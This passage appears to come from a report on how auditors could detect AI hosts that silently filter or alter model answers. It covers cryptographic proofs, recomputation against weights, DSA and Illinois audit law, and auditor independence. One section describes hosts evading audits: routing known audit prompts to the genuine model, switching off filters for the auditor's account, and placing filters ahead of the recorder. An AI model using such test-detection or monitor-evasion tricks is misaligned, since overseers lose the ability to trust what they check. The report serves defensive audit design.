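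Most hosts won't publish all that code, but an auditor could read it in confidence and publish its hash. Customers could then use attestation to check that the same code handled their answers. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that attestation identifies code without showing that the code is harmless, so the hash has to come from audited source that others can rebuild. The block list needs to be audited and hashed too, since a host can add a name to it without changing any code. *KNOX* (2026) binds an AI agent's policy to a signature so that nobody can later swap it for a more permissive one, and a host could sign its filter rules similarly.

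Users still have to trust the company that made the hardware. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists this as one of the factors that determine how strong such evidence is.

### Proofs and checks against stated weights

A *zero-knowledge proof* would let the host show that it had performed a computation correctly without revealing secrets such as the model's weights. It relies on mathematics rather than a trusted chip, but it is slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an existing system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a fairly small model with 7 billion parameters. At one such proof per answer, the invented host would need about 9,000 machines running nonstop. Proving a random 3,000 answers would take one machine about two weeks.

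The paper's own method is much faster. The host commits to its computation in 5.8 milliseconds, and the client can check a proof in about 12 milliseconds. But the proof covers only a sampled path through the network, not the whole calculation, so a small deviation is more likely to go undetected. The proof is also 3.4 MB, far larger than the answer, and it reveals some of the weights.

*FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes a way to prove that a visible response came from a configuration the host had committed to, including its hidden prompts, without revealing that configuration. This would cover some changes a host makes before generation. The proof allows a small share of tokens to fail its checks, up to a public threshold. If the threshold were 1 percent, a host could change four tokens in a 400-token answer, enough to replace a name.

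An auditor with access to the weights can instead recompute the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) uses the same random seed as the host and compares the host's tokens with those that a trusted copy of the model predicts. The host doesn't have to do anything extra. Within 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly separated ordinary answers from those of a model with heavily rounded weights. It should also detect a deleted sentence, because the next token wouldn't fit the text before it, but the tests covered rounding, sampling errors and simulated bugs, not deletions.

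| Method | What it proves | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed raw output | Nobody changed the text after signing | Under a millisecond | Changes before signing; a dishonest signer |
| Attestation | A known program handled the answer | 25–38% slower, plus 0.1 seconds | Filters outside that program or in its private parts |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A stated computation produced the text | 388 seconds for a small model | Filters outside that computation |
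| Check against weights | The text fits the stated model and prompt | Nothing extra for the host; the auditor reruns the model | Input blocks; anything in a prompt the auditor can't see |

Of these methods, signatures are the easiest to introduce now. Recomputation suits an auditor who already has access to the weights.

### What existing audit and scoring schemes would catch

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor gets access to relevant data and premises and gives an opinion on whether the company met its duties under the Act. ChatGPT, as a designated search engine, will be subject to this rule. But since the Act has no clear duty to announce altered answers, the auditor would probably examine silent filtering only as a risk to freedom of expression.

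Article 40 lets regulators demand data from these companies and lets approved researchers request non-public data to study systemic risks in the EU. A researcher might ask OpenAI for blocked answers by topic and country. OpenAI could object that the data would expose trade secrets, but it would have to propose another way to provide what the researcher needs. This route may work better than the annual audit for studying filtering, since the researcher chooses the question.

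The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires annual independent audits, from 1 January 2028, of companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work and publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

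Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the Illinois audit with the EU's, but the Illinois audit covers compliance with rules on catastrophic risk, so an auditor might never open the list of blocked names. Neither the Illinois law nor California's SB 53 applies to the invented host.

Voluntary scoring covers more companies than an audit does, but it verifies less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, partly because the researchers had changed the indicators and made some stricter. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Only 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74 percent the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

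Three of the index's indicators come close to covering filtering. They cover whether a company publishes statistics on enforcing its usage policy, regional differences in its policies, and a default system prompt. None covers the number of altered answers, and the 2025 edition replaced earlier indicators on justifications and appeals. The index also scores companies as developers, so it can miss what a cloud host does to another company's model. A future edition could add an indicator for the number of interventions in each category.

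Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) assesses what 13 organisations publish about their models' effects. It warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly rely on disclosures that are not made public.

| Scheme | Who takes part | What reviewers see | Would it find a silent name filter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 37 | Very large platforms and search engines | Relevant internal data and premises | Only if the auditor treats it as part of a DSA duty |
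| DSA, Article 40 | The same companies | Data for approved research | Possibly, if a researcher asks for the right data |
| Illinois SB 315 | The largest developers | Materials needed to check the safety rules | Unlikely |
| Transparency Index | Companies the researchers select | Public information and company reports | No |

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. SB 315 bans fees that depend on the result and forbids the auditor and developer from holding a financial interest in each other, but the developer still chooses the auditor. The EU rules go further by limiting an auditor to ten consecutive years with the same company and barring it from selling that company related services for a year before and after the audit.

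Brundage and colleagues note that other industries often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10 or 15 percent of the auditor's fees. With so few large AI companies, auditors may struggle to stay below that threshold. A regulator could instead assign auditors and pay them from a levy on hosts. Former employees of a host could contribute technical knowledge to its audit, but they shouldn't lead it soon after leaving.

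### Hosts that behave differently when tested

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a provider that recognises known audit prompts and sends them to the genuine model, while other customers get a substitute. A host could similarly switch off a filter for the auditor's account.

Sampling real traffic makes it harder for a host to treat audits differently from ordinary use, provided the host can't predict which answers the auditor will choose. The host could log hashes of every raw and delivered output, combine them in a Merkle tree, and publish the day's root at midnight. The auditor would select answers at random only after that and request their texts, so the host would have to keep the day's texts until the draw. The auditor can also buy ordinary subscriptions under other names, send fresh prompts, and compare the results with those from the official audit account.

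A host could also place a filter in front of the recorder. The auditor can test for this by recomputing some of the recorded text from the weights. Staff may know about a filter that isn't in the inventory, so Brundage and colleagues suggest giving whistleblowers protected channels and even rewards.

### Keeping filter rules confidential

The auditor needs to see names, thresholds and orders that the host can't safely publish. SB 315 lets a developer restrict copying and note-taking and require auditors to read documents on its premises. The host can also limit the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team. The auditor's public report would give the number and types of rules the team examined and the errors it found, without the names or thresholds.

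Hosts can abuse confidentiality to avoid scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification. If a legal order forbids the host to show a rule even to the auditor, the audit report should disclose the gap as far as the law allows: "We examined 49 of the 50 active rules. The host withheld one, citing a legal restriction." The recorder could still count how many answers the withheld rule changed, if the order permits it.
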